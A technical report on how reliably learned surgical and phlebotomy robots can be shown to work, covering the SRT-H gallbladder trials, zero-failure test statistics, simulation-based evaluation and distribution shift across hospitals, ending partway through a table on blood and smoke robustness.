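The robot was a da Vinci. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the work, explains how the robot's two policies divided the job. Every three seconds, the higher-level policy took in the five most recent endoscope images and produced three outputs:

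- the next step of the operation
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needed to correct its position
- a correction, chosen from 18 kinds of movement.

The lower-level policy received the correction if the flag was "yes" and the next step otherwise. It combined that instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, then generated about two seconds of movement.

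The team trained the models on about 18,000 short demonstrations. *ImitateCholec*, which describes a public dataset for this procedure, reports that the recordings total about 20 hours and come from 34 pig gallbladders. The recordings include the recoveries from deliberately bad positions.

The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders not used in training. It completed all 17 steps on each one, 136 steps in total, without anyone intervening in its movements. Eight operations are still too few to show that failures are rare.

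The robot corrected its own mistakes about six times per procedure on average, or roughly 48 times in total, according to ZME Science. If each correction belonged to a different step, the robot got about 65% of the steps right the first time. The 100% is therefore the success rate after self-correction, which works only while an error is still reversible.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the higher-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time and picked the right correction 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, a 3% error rate means a wrong next step about every 100 seconds on average. The procedure could still succeed because the policy decided again three seconds later. A developer therefore cannot work out the whole robot's failure rate from the accuracy of one part, or the reverse.

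The team also added red dye to imitate blood, which the models had not seen in training, and moved the robot's starting position. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot still performed flawlessly.

The team tested four reduced versions of the system to find out which parts of the design mattered. One had no corrective instructions, one had no wrist cameras, one skipped a stage of extra training in which the higher-level policy learned from language feedback while the robot was running, and one replaced the two levels with a single policy. The team compared success, duration and recovery from bad positions, and *SRT-H* concludes that the two-level design makes the robot better at recovering. Tests like these are useful for opaque models because researchers can run them without understanding the weights. They can show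 that a component helps on the tissue tested, but not how the model uses it or when it will stop helping.

In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments more smoothly and moved them less, but took nearly 41% longer. The team had altered the robot's instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without closing on the tissue, so that the surgeon could work on the same gallbladders. This part of the study therefore compared movements and could not show whether the robot or the surgeon would have injured a duct less often.

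The robot did the clipping and cutting but not the work before and after, and it paused for people to load new clips and to swap the clip applier for the cutter. Some news coverage overstated this, including a ZME Science headline that described a full operation with zero help from humans. The tissue came from dead animals, so it did not bleed or move with breathing. In a real operation, blood and other tissue can also block the camera's view. Axel Krieger, who led the research, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could take over at any time.

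### Following a suture in open surgery

When a surgeon sews a long wound, an assistant grasps the trailing thread after each stitch and pulls it taut. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught this task to a low-cost robot arm with two webcams, one on the arm and one at the side. They collected 160 demonstrations on a silicone skin pad, totaling less than an hour of movement.

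The team trained four policies and gave each 20 attempts to find and grasp a thread that a person held still. In the first set of tests, a blue surgical drape covered the table, as it had in training. The team then removed the drape, exposing the tabletop, instruments and other clutter to the cameras.

| Policy | Weights | Success with the drape | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 52 million | 50% | 10% |
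| Diffusion Policy | 263 million | 65% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 65% | 40% |
| π0 | 3.5 billion | 75% | 50% |

The largest model did best here, unlike in the skull-base videos. Size may not be the reason, because SmolVLA and π0 had also learned from other data before the team trained them on sutures. With 20 attempts each, the gap between 65% and 75% is only two attempts. The drop without the drape is much larger, and Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt at the thread in 90% of those trials.

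The team sorted the failures by watching them. With the drape in place, the most common mistake was to stop short of the thread or reach past it, which happened in 20% to 35% of all attempts. Without the side camera, it happened in 40% to 65%. More demonstrations did little to reduce it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cameras do not give the policies enough information about depth. The team could find this probable cause by changing the inputs and watching the result, so opacity was not the main obstacle here, and better cameras might help more than a readable model would.

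In a last test, π0 assisted a surgeon who was sewing the silicone pad. The robot handled 23 of 25 stitches correctly, or 92%, compared with 75% in the earlier test. The policy was the same, but a stitch now counted as a success even if the surgeon nudged the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do with human assistants. The 92% therefore measures the combined performance of the surgeon and the robot.

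The robot's success rate was lower for whole seams than for single stitches. The surgeon sewed five rows of five stitches, and the robot got through only three of the rows without forcing the surgeon to stop. If failures were independent, a 92% success rate per stitch would leave about 66% of rows uninterrupted (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66), close to the three in five that the team saw. A hospital would have to decide whether to judge the robot by stitches or by seams before it could say whether the robot was good enough.

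### Robots that draw blood or steer a camera

Some robots outside surgery have already worked on thousands of patients. Drawing blood suits a robot well because the task is short, it is the same every time, and a failure usually means a second needle stick rather than a lasting injury. The acceptable failure rate is therefore much higher than for clipping a duct.

In Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device*, an early device succeeded in 87% of 31 people. A much larger study, *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot*, began with 6,255 patients willing to use the robot. Staff excluded 164 because of tattoos or scars, 75 changed their minds, and the robot rejected another 50. It punctured the remaining 5,966 and drew blood successfully from 5,628, a reported success rate of 94.3%, which means about one puncture in 18 failed.

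The rate depends on whether the patients that the robot did not attempt are included.

| Patients counted | Number | Share with a successful draw |
|---|---|---|
| Those the robot punctured | 5,966 | 94.3% |
| Those plus the 50 the robot rejected | 6,016 | 93.6% |
| Those plus the 164 with tattoos or scars | 6,180 | 91.1% |

All three figures are correct. The first is the most relevant to a patient about to have blood drawn, and the last to a clinic planning how many staff it needs. Turning difficult patients away is a sensible safety measure, because a person can then draw their blood, but it makes comparisons with staff misleading if the staff have to take everyone. It would be similarly misleading to compare the injury rate of a surgical robot that handed over every inflamed gallbladder with that of surgeons who operated on every patient.

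The most advanced of these devices is Aletta, from the Dutch company Vitestro. CAP TODAY's *Vitestro raises financing to advance Aletta robotic phlebotomy device* (2026) describes it as combining imaging, robotics and AI to find a suitable vein and guide the needle. A trial enrolled 1,633 patients in three Dutch outpatient departments, and the laboratory magazine CLP reports a high first-attempt success rate. The FDA has since authorised the device, according to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026). The article rates Aletta as comparable to trained staff "on attempted sticks" and adds that a person still handles patients the device screens out.

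*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a learned model that steers an endoscope in response to spoken instructions, with ten attempts at each of six tasks. The model succeeded every time at focusing, giving an overview and stopping. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts at both finding an instrument's tip and following it, but in only five of ten at keeping the horizon level. Its overall success rate was 51 out of 60, or 85%, much higher than its rate on the horizon task. As with the sutures, part of the failure has a known cause in the design. The model receives only the current image, so it has no record of how the camera has just moved or which areas it has already shown.

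*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* took camera control further by using learned models to steer the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in vivo (in a living body). The system gave consistently better views than a human camera assistant, and participants reported a lower workload. These results are useful, but they don't establish a failure rate, because a camera that gives a better view on average could still lose sight of an instrument at the moment it cuts.

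### How little had been tested in people

Most research on AI in surgical robots has not involved patients. Vasey, Lippert and colleagues (2022), in *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, reviewed 129 studies published up to May 2022 and found no clinical investigation in humans. Of these studies, 116 (90%) used simulation or artificial materials, nine used animal or other organic tissue outside the body, and four used live pigs.

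The review also found that most studies scored the model itself, for example by how well it classified images or located objects. Only 28 of the 129 measured how well the application or the robot's procedure worked. Vasey and colleagues add that 90% accuracy in finding the tissue to remove might be good enough if a surgeon approves every plan, but not if the surgeon checks only occasionally.

The absence of human studies may partly reflect what companies publish. Vasey and colleagues suggest that some companies may keep results private to protect their inventions, or test a complete robot without mentioning the AI inside it. The review also excluded radiosurgery and robots that only insert a straight needle, so the blood-drawing trials do not contradict it.

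The review is more than four years old, and the field has grown quickly. But *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a newer review of 220 studies published up to March 2026, still found mostly simulations. It also reports that fewer than 3% of the applied studies used explicit safety constraints, formal verification (a mathematical proof about the software's behaviour) or an evaluation designed around regulators' requirements.

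The rabbit experiment by Yee and colleagues is one of the most advanced since then. The team chose a design in the simulator, retrained it on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, and used it on four others. The robot held real electrosurgical instruments, which cut tissue with an electric current. In three animals, the policy carried out the appendectomy from the first grasp to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safeguard in the robot's controller stopped an arm before the policy had moved it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

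The success rate is three out of four for the whole system, or three out of three for the policy alone. A patient would care about the system's rate, since a robot that cannot start is no use to them, while a developer trying to improve the policy needs the policy's rate.

Both figures are for a robot working with a surgeon's help. The policy needed the current phase of the operation as an input, which a separate learned model was meant to recognise from the video. That model's output matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6% of the control steps, so the surgeon supplied the phase by pressing a key. The policy was in control for a total of about 66 seconds across the three completed operations.

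## Calculating what a run of successful tests proves

The gallbladder robot in *SRT-H* completed all eight procedures, but a robot that fails fairly often can also succeed eight times in a row. Probability theory shows how high the *SRT-H* robot's failure rate could still be, and the same calculation shows how many consecutive successes a manufacturer needs to rule out a given rate.

### The bound when no test fails

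Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. As with the steps of a procedure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean record is down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For eight runs, p is 0.31. A robot that failed in 31% of procedures would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing eight in a row, so the *SRT-H* result rules out only failure rates above 31%. For the policy that succeeded on all three rabbits it operated on, the bound is 63%.

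Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound for a long test is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule needs only the number of runs and their results, so it also works for opaque models. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact formula for software that estimates shoppers' ages. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses the rule of three for models that detect objects with a car's laser scanner.

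A developer cannot improve the result by counting steps instead of whole procedures. The *SRT-H* robot completed 136 steps without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on its failure rate per step. A robot that failed at 2.2% of steps would fail in 31% of 17-step procedures, which matches the bound from counting whole procedures.

The table shows how many runs it takes to rule out failure rates higher than the one in the first column. It includes the surgeons' injury rate of 0.23% and the limit from the worked example, one wrong identification in 8,000 clips or cuts.

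| Failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| 0.23% | 1,300 | 2,100 | 2,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 | 38,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

These figures are rounded. The exact number for 1 in 1,000 is 2,995, which *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also gives for software that reads financial documents.

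A robot's true failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing without a failure. If the rate is half the limit, the robot will pass only 22% of the time, and even at a tenth of the limit, only 74%. A good robot is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system that fails about half as often as the limit allows. To give a robot like that an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is below 0.23%, the test would need about 8,500 operations and would allow up to 12 injuries, all to real people if the trial were done on patients.

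### What one failure does

One failure raises the number of runs needed by nearly 60%, because the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. But a manufacturer that sees a dangerous failure will usually want to repair the software, and then has to decide how much of the old test still applies to the repaired version.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes this problem at a nuclear reactor. The utility wanted to show with 99% confidence that its emergency shutdown software failed less than once in 1,000 demands. That required 4,603 demands without a failure, or 6,636 with one. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so any failure meant a repair and a new test.

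One proposal was to repeat the original test after each repair. Littlewood and Wright object that even bad software will pass if it can take the same test enough times. For example, a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without failure, so with 14 attempts it would probably pass at least once. They also argue that an early failure is evidence of poor quality, and that repeating the original test ignores this evidence. Under one of their rules, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must complete 5,635 demands without failure. Under the rule they prefer, the new test is always longer than the one that ended in failure.

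### Failure rates that testing cannot establish

Life-critical systems such as flight controls traditionally have to meet far stricter limits on the chance of failure, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system against the strictest limit. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails after 10 billion hours on average. To see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for an average of 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

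Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program went from failing on 98% of inputs to failing on 0.08% as testers removed faults. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

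The other shortcut is to run several separately written programs and follow the majority. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs, and their failures are independent, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Learned models trained on the same videos could easily share errors too.

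Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking how long a system that has not failed is likely to keep working. If nothing else is known about a system that has run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a century without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another century without one.

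A run of 1,300 operations without an injury would be enough to show that a robot meets the surgeons' standard. Proving a lower injury rate takes more operations, which limits how close to perfect anyone can prove a robot to be. To rule out an injury rate above one in a million, a manufacturer would need 3 million operations without an injury, about four times the number of gallbladder removals in the 12 years of Medicare claims that Mullens and colleagues studied. By the rule of three, showing that a continuously running function meets the highest level of IEC 61508 would take 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years.

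Faster computers help only partly. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that acts rarely and takes little time to test. A recognition model can process a stored image in a fraction of a second, but the manufacturer still has to collect images from enough different patients and have experts label them.

### Independent runs

The bound assumes that the runs are independent, but frames from the same operation are not. Suppose a model had labelled all 20,016 test frames in the skull-base study correctly. If each frame counted as an independent run, the bound would put the model's error rate below 1 in 6,700. But the frames came from only 13 operations, and if each operation counted as one run, the model could still make errors in up to 21% of new operations.

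The gallbladder example has the same problem. With eight clips or cuts per operation, 3,000 operations provide the 24,000 error-free actions needed to rule out an error rate above one in 8,000, but only if the eight actions are independent. The manufacturer can avoid this assumption by counting operations instead of actions. It originally allowed the recognition model 10 injuries in 10,000 operations, and 3,000 operations without a wrong identification are enough to show that the model meets that limit, even if errors cluster within an operation.

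Whole operations can also resemble one another, for example if all the animals come from one farm or all the patients from one surgeon. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated how doubt about the independence of tests affects the confidence an assessor can justify. In one example, the assessor wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and is already 75% confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000. If the assessor has even a small doubt about independence, failure-free tests at first raise the justified confidence and then begin to lower it.

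A very long clean record has two possible explanations. The system may be reliable, or the test may be unable to reveal its failures, perhaps because all the cases are easy or the scoring misses mistakes. More clean runs cannot show which is true. In one example, 100,000 clean tests gave a 99% confidence upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 21,000 if the tests were independent. If the assessor allowed a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the bound rose to 1 in 10.

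That second figure is the worst case across all beliefs consistent with what the assessor is willing to state, not an estimate of the real failure rate. It does show that a manufacturer should look for evidence that its test can detect failures, for example by planting known errors in the test videos and checking whether the reviewers find them. Salako and Zhao also found that confidence can keep growing if the software is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, but they do not expect this of driving software that relies on machine learning. That argument would be just as hard to make for a model that recognises anatomy.

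### Cases from real use, scored correctly

The test cases also have to be a random sample of the cases the robot will be used on. Suppose a fifth of patients have badly inflamed gallbladders, and the model misidentifies the duct in 5% of them but makes no mistakes in anyone else. Its overall failure rate is 1%, ten times the allowed rate, but a test that left those patients out would never find a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* warns that existing test cases often do not match the distribution of cases in real use.

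The formula uses a single p, but Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that a model is more likely to fail on some cases than others. The formula still works if the test cases are sampled randomly, because p is then the average failure rate over all patients. But the average can be low even when the rate in one group is dangerously high. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 among patients with inflamed gallbladders, the manufacturer needs 3,000 failure-free operations on those patients alone.

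Reviewers must also score every run correctly. If they miss half of the failures, a clean record supports a bound of only about 6/n, so the manufacturer needs twice as many runs to reach the same bound. Some failures can't be scored on the day of the test. The Medicare study counted repairs up to a year later. Tests on removed tissue have no patients to follow, so they can count misplaced clips but not injuries to patients.

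Testers also have to set the threshold for counting a detection before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set theirs afterwards, at the lowest value that produced no dangerous errors, and acknowledge that this can make a system look more reliable than it is.

### Why retraining resets the count

The runs all have to test the same model. If a developer retrains it after 2,000 clean operations, those operations tested the old version. The new version may be better, but the old results do not prove it.

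The same problem exists with ordinary software. Littlewood and Wright note that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the program. But an engineer who changes one written rule can often show which other parts of the program depend on it. Retraining can change millions of weights at once. A developer who adds videos of inflamed gallbladders to the training data cannot tell from the new weights whether the model still recognises the duct in other patients, so opacity directly increases the amount of testing needed.

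An improving trend does not supply the missing evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used 51 months of data from the self-driving car company Waymo to predict how far its cars would drive before a human next had to take over. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe, because the latest update could break the trend and nobody would know until the next failure.

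A developer can easily run a new version of a recognition model on the old test videos. The videos remain a fair test only if nobody has used them to train the model or to choose between versions. A new version of a policy that moves a robot needs new physical runs, because its movements change what happens next. The old version's results can still count as supporting evidence if there are good reasons to think the new version is no worse, but how much they count depends on those reasons.

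### Combining tests with prior evidence

A manufacturer usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian inference can take this into account. The assessor describes their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Wright found that if the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, the number of clean runs needed differs from the earlier figure by exactly one.

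A more optimistic prior can shorten the test, but few assessors could justify a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of them. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. When no test has failed, that prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above the limit p. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

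θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 operations and the goal is one in 10,000. The table shows how many failure-free operations are needed for 95% confidence.

| Confidence before testing that the robot meets the goal | Clean operations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without prior evidence, 2,995 successful tests are needed. Strong prior confidence therefore saves a lot of testing, but with weak confidence this method requires more tests than the ordinary one. In the last row, the assessor was already confident enough before the first test, so the case for safety depends entirely on the reasons for that confidence.

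Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, the ordinary method requires 275 million miles driven without any. The conservative method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with 10%. After a fatal accident, the advantage of strong prior confidence can disappear. In another example, with one death, the conservative method required 3.88 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion for Bayesian inference with a prior that treated all rates as equally likely.

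Engineers need good grounds for 90% confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A surgical robot could have a hand-written rule that keeps its instruments inside a zone the surgeon has approved. This rule would support confidence that the robot stays in the zone, but not that it clips the right duct. Opacity removes much of the evidence that engineers would normally use to justify confidence in the learned model itself. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying strong enough prior beliefs for self-driving cars is an unsolved problem.

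### Can simulation supply the missing runs?

Simulation can reach these sample sizes, because a computer can run 30,000 operations without using any tissue or endangering a patient. But a clean record in simulation applies to the real robot only if the manufacturer can show that the simulator reproduces the situations in which the real robot fails.

That was possible for the reactor software. Its inputs were sensor readings, and the parties agreed that the utility's simulator could generate them with the same statistics as in real use. Soft tissue is much harder to simulate. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* that even advanced simulators do not realistically model tissue made of several materials. They instead trained a video model on recordings of a da Vinci robot. Given an image and the robot's next movements, the model generates the frames that should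 follow.

The team compared this simulator with the real robot on four sewing tasks, using three policies at two stages of training and ten real attempts for each combination. Policies that did better in simulation generally did better on the robot, with a correlation of 0.72 when people judged the simulated videos and 0.76 when software did. But the simulator overstated success rates by 14 to 15 percentage points on average. In some videos, a needle jumped into a misaligned gripper. An earlier version, trained only on successful attempts, overstated success by 32.5 points. In a smaller test, a version of the *SRT-H* policy that relied on the endoscope alone succeeded in eight of nine attempts in simulation and seven of nine on the real robot.

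This is accurate enough for choosing which policy to try next, but an error of 14 percentage points is 140 times a limit of 1 in 1,000. The simulator is also a learned model, as opaque as the policies being tested.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, offer a way to correct the bias. They run some of the same situations on the real robot and in simulation, measure the average difference, and add it to the average from a much larger number of simulated runs:

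estimated success rate = average in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result)

In tests with robot arms that handle objects, this method gave equally precise results with 20% to 25% fewer physical runs. When the simulator was too inaccurate, the method did not reduce the number of physical runs needed.

Their method estimates average performance and can do little to shorten a test for rare failures. Even if a simulated robot completes a million operations without an injury, the real one could still injure a patient in a situation where the simulated one succeeds. To show that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 real operations without such an injury, as many as it would need without the simulator. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out, because a manufacturer can check a dangerous movement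 found in simulation with a few runs on the real robot.

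## Checking whether test results carry over to new patients and hospitals

A run of 3,000 operations without a failure supports a low failure rate only for operations like those 3,000. The next hospital may have different patients, cameras and surgeons, so the model may receive data that differs from the data developers used to train and test it. This difference is called distribution shift. A manufacturer that overlooks it can measure the failure rate correctly in its tests but badly misjudge the rate at the next hospital.

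### How a shift lowers accuracy

Training reinforces any pattern in the examples that helps the model reproduce the labels. Suppose all the training videos for a gallbladder robot come from one hospital, where the duct always runs from the upper left of the picture to the lower right. The model may learn to rely partly on that direction. If the test videos come from the same hospital, they share the pattern and the model scores well. At a second hospital, surgeons insert the camera elsewhere, so the duct runs the other way in the picture. The anatomy is the same, but relying on direction now leads the model to the wrong structure, and accuracy falls.

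The failure rate can also rise without any new kind of case, because it depends on the mix of patients:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of patients in each group × failure rate in that group)

The model in the earlier example failed only in patients with badly inflamed gallbladders. Its overall failure rate was 1% when these patients made up a fifth of all patients, and it would be 2.5% at a hospital where they made up half. An evaluator who knows the failure rate in each group can predict that change. But if the model relies on a cue that stops working, an evaluator can't predict the new failure rate unless someone has tested the model without that cue.

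*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) lists lighting, camera angles, anatomy, instruments, techniques and surgeons' preferences among the variations that training data should cover. The table gives examples of how these differences could cause errors.

| What differs | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | A vessel branches in a place where no training patient's did |
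| Bleeding | Blood hides part of an instrument, and the model leaves that part out of its outline |
| Smoke from electrosurgery | The model labels white haze as an instrument |
| Camera | Colours, sharpness or viewing angle change |
| Instruments | Another maker's tools look different, or worn cables change how the tip moves |
| Surgeon's technique | The steps come in a different order |
| Hospital | Several of these change at once, along with the mix of patients |

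### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being causally related to it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites the documented example of chest drains in X-rays. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so if many of the patients with collapsed lungs in a dataset have already been treated, a model can score well by detecting drains. But the patients who most need the diagnosis haven't been treated yet, so their X-rays show no drain.

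According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), shortcuts can also come from a scanner's artefacts or a hospital's way of working. Test images from the same hospital contain the same cues, so relying on them raises a model's score on an ordinary test. Inspecting the images may not reveal the cues either. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used signs of the patient's sex and race, even where people could not see those signs.

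Models for surgery have similar weaknesses. *SurgXBench* (2025) covered parts of surgical images and found signs that some models rely on the organs in the background to name an instrument. *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry* (2025) found that models trained to recognise staff in a simulated operating room focused on the street shoes under the staff's gowns.

### Steering a wire through the veins of the brain

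In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (October 2026), Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues show how much a new anatomy can matter. They trained policies to navigate the route for a brain implant, the Stentrode. It is a mesh tube with electrodes that record brain signals so that a paralysed person can control a computer. Doctors deliver it through the veins, steering a guidewire and a catheter by hand under X-ray.

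The team divided the route into two tasks. The first leads from the jugular vein in the neck, past several junctions, to the lower end of the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. The second follows that vein upwards.

Only two models of brain veins were available, so the team used one for training and the other for testing. To add variety, they randomly changed the length and width of the training veins by up to 20% and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. They trained the policies by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. Each policy received the target, the last movement, and the current and previous positions of three points near the tip of the wire, but not the X-ray image or the shape of the veins. It could therefore detect that a junction was in an unfamiliar place only from how the wire moved.

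For each task and set of veins, the team ran 250 attempts in simulation and five with a real robot, which moved a wire through 3D-printed plastic veins.

| Task | Veins | Success in simulation | Success with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck to the lower end of the sinus | Training | 85.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Neck to the lower end of the sinus | New | 42.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Along the sinus to the top | Training | 98.4% | 4 of 5 |
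| Along the sinus to the top | New | 91.6% | 4 of 5 |

The route for the first task was slightly shorter in the new veins than in the training veins (212 millimetres compared with 225) and about equally winding, with a ratio of length to straight-line distance of 1.73 compared with 1.72. Based on these measures, one would have expected similar results in both sets of veins. Robertshaw and colleagues suspect that their random changes did not produce enough variety at the junctions.

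The 250 attempts give a fairly precise estimate of the success rate for the new veins, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 48%. But they all took place in one anatomy, and a sample of one anatomy provides very little evidence about the next patient.

The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, or 70%. In one failed run, the wire entered the jugular vein on the wrong side. In the other five, it got stuck, twice in small side branches. Friction against the rigid plastic contributed to all four failures in the new veins, so real veins might give different results. The study also defined success as reaching the target and did not measure the force on the vein wall, which means a run could count as a success even if the wire pressed hard enough to injure a patient.

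For each task, the team also trained a separate model to estimate the chance of failure within the next 20 control steps. This failure predictor gave a warning when that chance reached 50%. In simulation, the predictors caught 99.3% to 100% of failures, depending on the task and veins, usually about three seconds ahead. They gave false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful attempts.

With the real robot, the estimated risk rose before failures but also during successful runs. In successful runs of the first task, it averaged more than 50% for much of the later part. Robertshaw and colleagues think the wire's motion, the timing or the measured positions differed from those in simulation. In the new plastic veins, a persistently high estimate made the robot pull the wire back, but the team did no matching runs without this response, so nobody knows whether it helped.

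Different shifts affected the policy and the predictor. On the first task, new veins halved the policy's success rate, but moving from simulation to plastic made little apparent difference (42% in simulation, two out of five runs in plastic). The predictor still caught 144 of 145 failures in the new simulated veins but became unreliable with the real robot. Five runs are too few to be sure of this contrast, but it is a good reason to test a monitor separately from the model it monitors.

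### The same operation in three hospitals

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, compared models that identify the current phase of a robotic prostate removal. They had 114 recordings from London, Milan and Beijing and trained one model in each city. They tested each model on recordings from its own hospital that were not used to train it, then tested the Milan and Beijing models on the nine London test recordings.

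| Model | Correct frames at its own hospital | Correct frames in London |
|---|---|---|
| London | 92.95% | 92.95% |
| Milan | 87.14% | 72.27% |
| Beijing | 89.35% | 62.66% |

The London model did well on the London recordings, so their difficulty alone does not explain the other models' lower accuracy. One likely cause is a difference in surgical technique. All 39 London operations followed the same order of steps. In Milan, surgeons always began dissecting behind the neck of the bladder before they freed the bladder from its surroundings, and most Beijing surgeons differed from London at another step. But the models' training data and image-processing networks also differed, so the study cannot separate these causes. With only nine recordings, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 64% to 79% for the Milan model and 56% to 69% for the Beijing model.

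Accuracy also varied widely between phases of the operation, which the overall figures don't show. In London, the Beijing model recognised 97% of the frames in which surgeons were freeing the bladder, and the Milan model recognised 55%. For the dissection behind the bladder neck, the Beijing model recognised only 13% and the Milan model 49%. Averaging the two models' outputs raised overall accuracy to 75%, but the combined model recognised only 26% of the dissection frames. A robot relying on it would therefore miss that phase more often than one using the Milan model alone.

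Results don't always fall this much. *CPKD* (2025) tested a model that recognises the phases of an endoscopic procedure for removing growths from the lining of the digestive tract. Accuracy was 88.88% on the original test set and 87.90% on 95 videos from two outside centres that used different tools. The Jaccard score fell further, from 82.59% to 77.12%. The size of the drop depends on the model, the hospitals and the score, so a manufacturer cannot rely on another study's figure for its own system.

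### Blood, smoke and poor light

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so comparing their results makes it hard to isolate one cause of a change in score. For *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded the movements of a da Vinci robot over animal tissue, then replayed them with imitation smoke from a fog machine, with fake blood, or with the camera light dimmed. The instruments followed the same path each time, so any change in the score came from the smoke, blood or lighting.

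The team tested several models on outlining the instruments and scored them with the Dice score, 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|), which runs from 0 to 1 like the Jaccard score but counts the overlap twice. The table shows results for two common networks trained only on clear images, and for one of them after further training on data that included every condition.

| Condition | UNet++, clear training images | nnU-Net, clear training images | UNet++, all conditions in training |
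|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| Fake blood | 0.931 | 0.752 | 0.966 |
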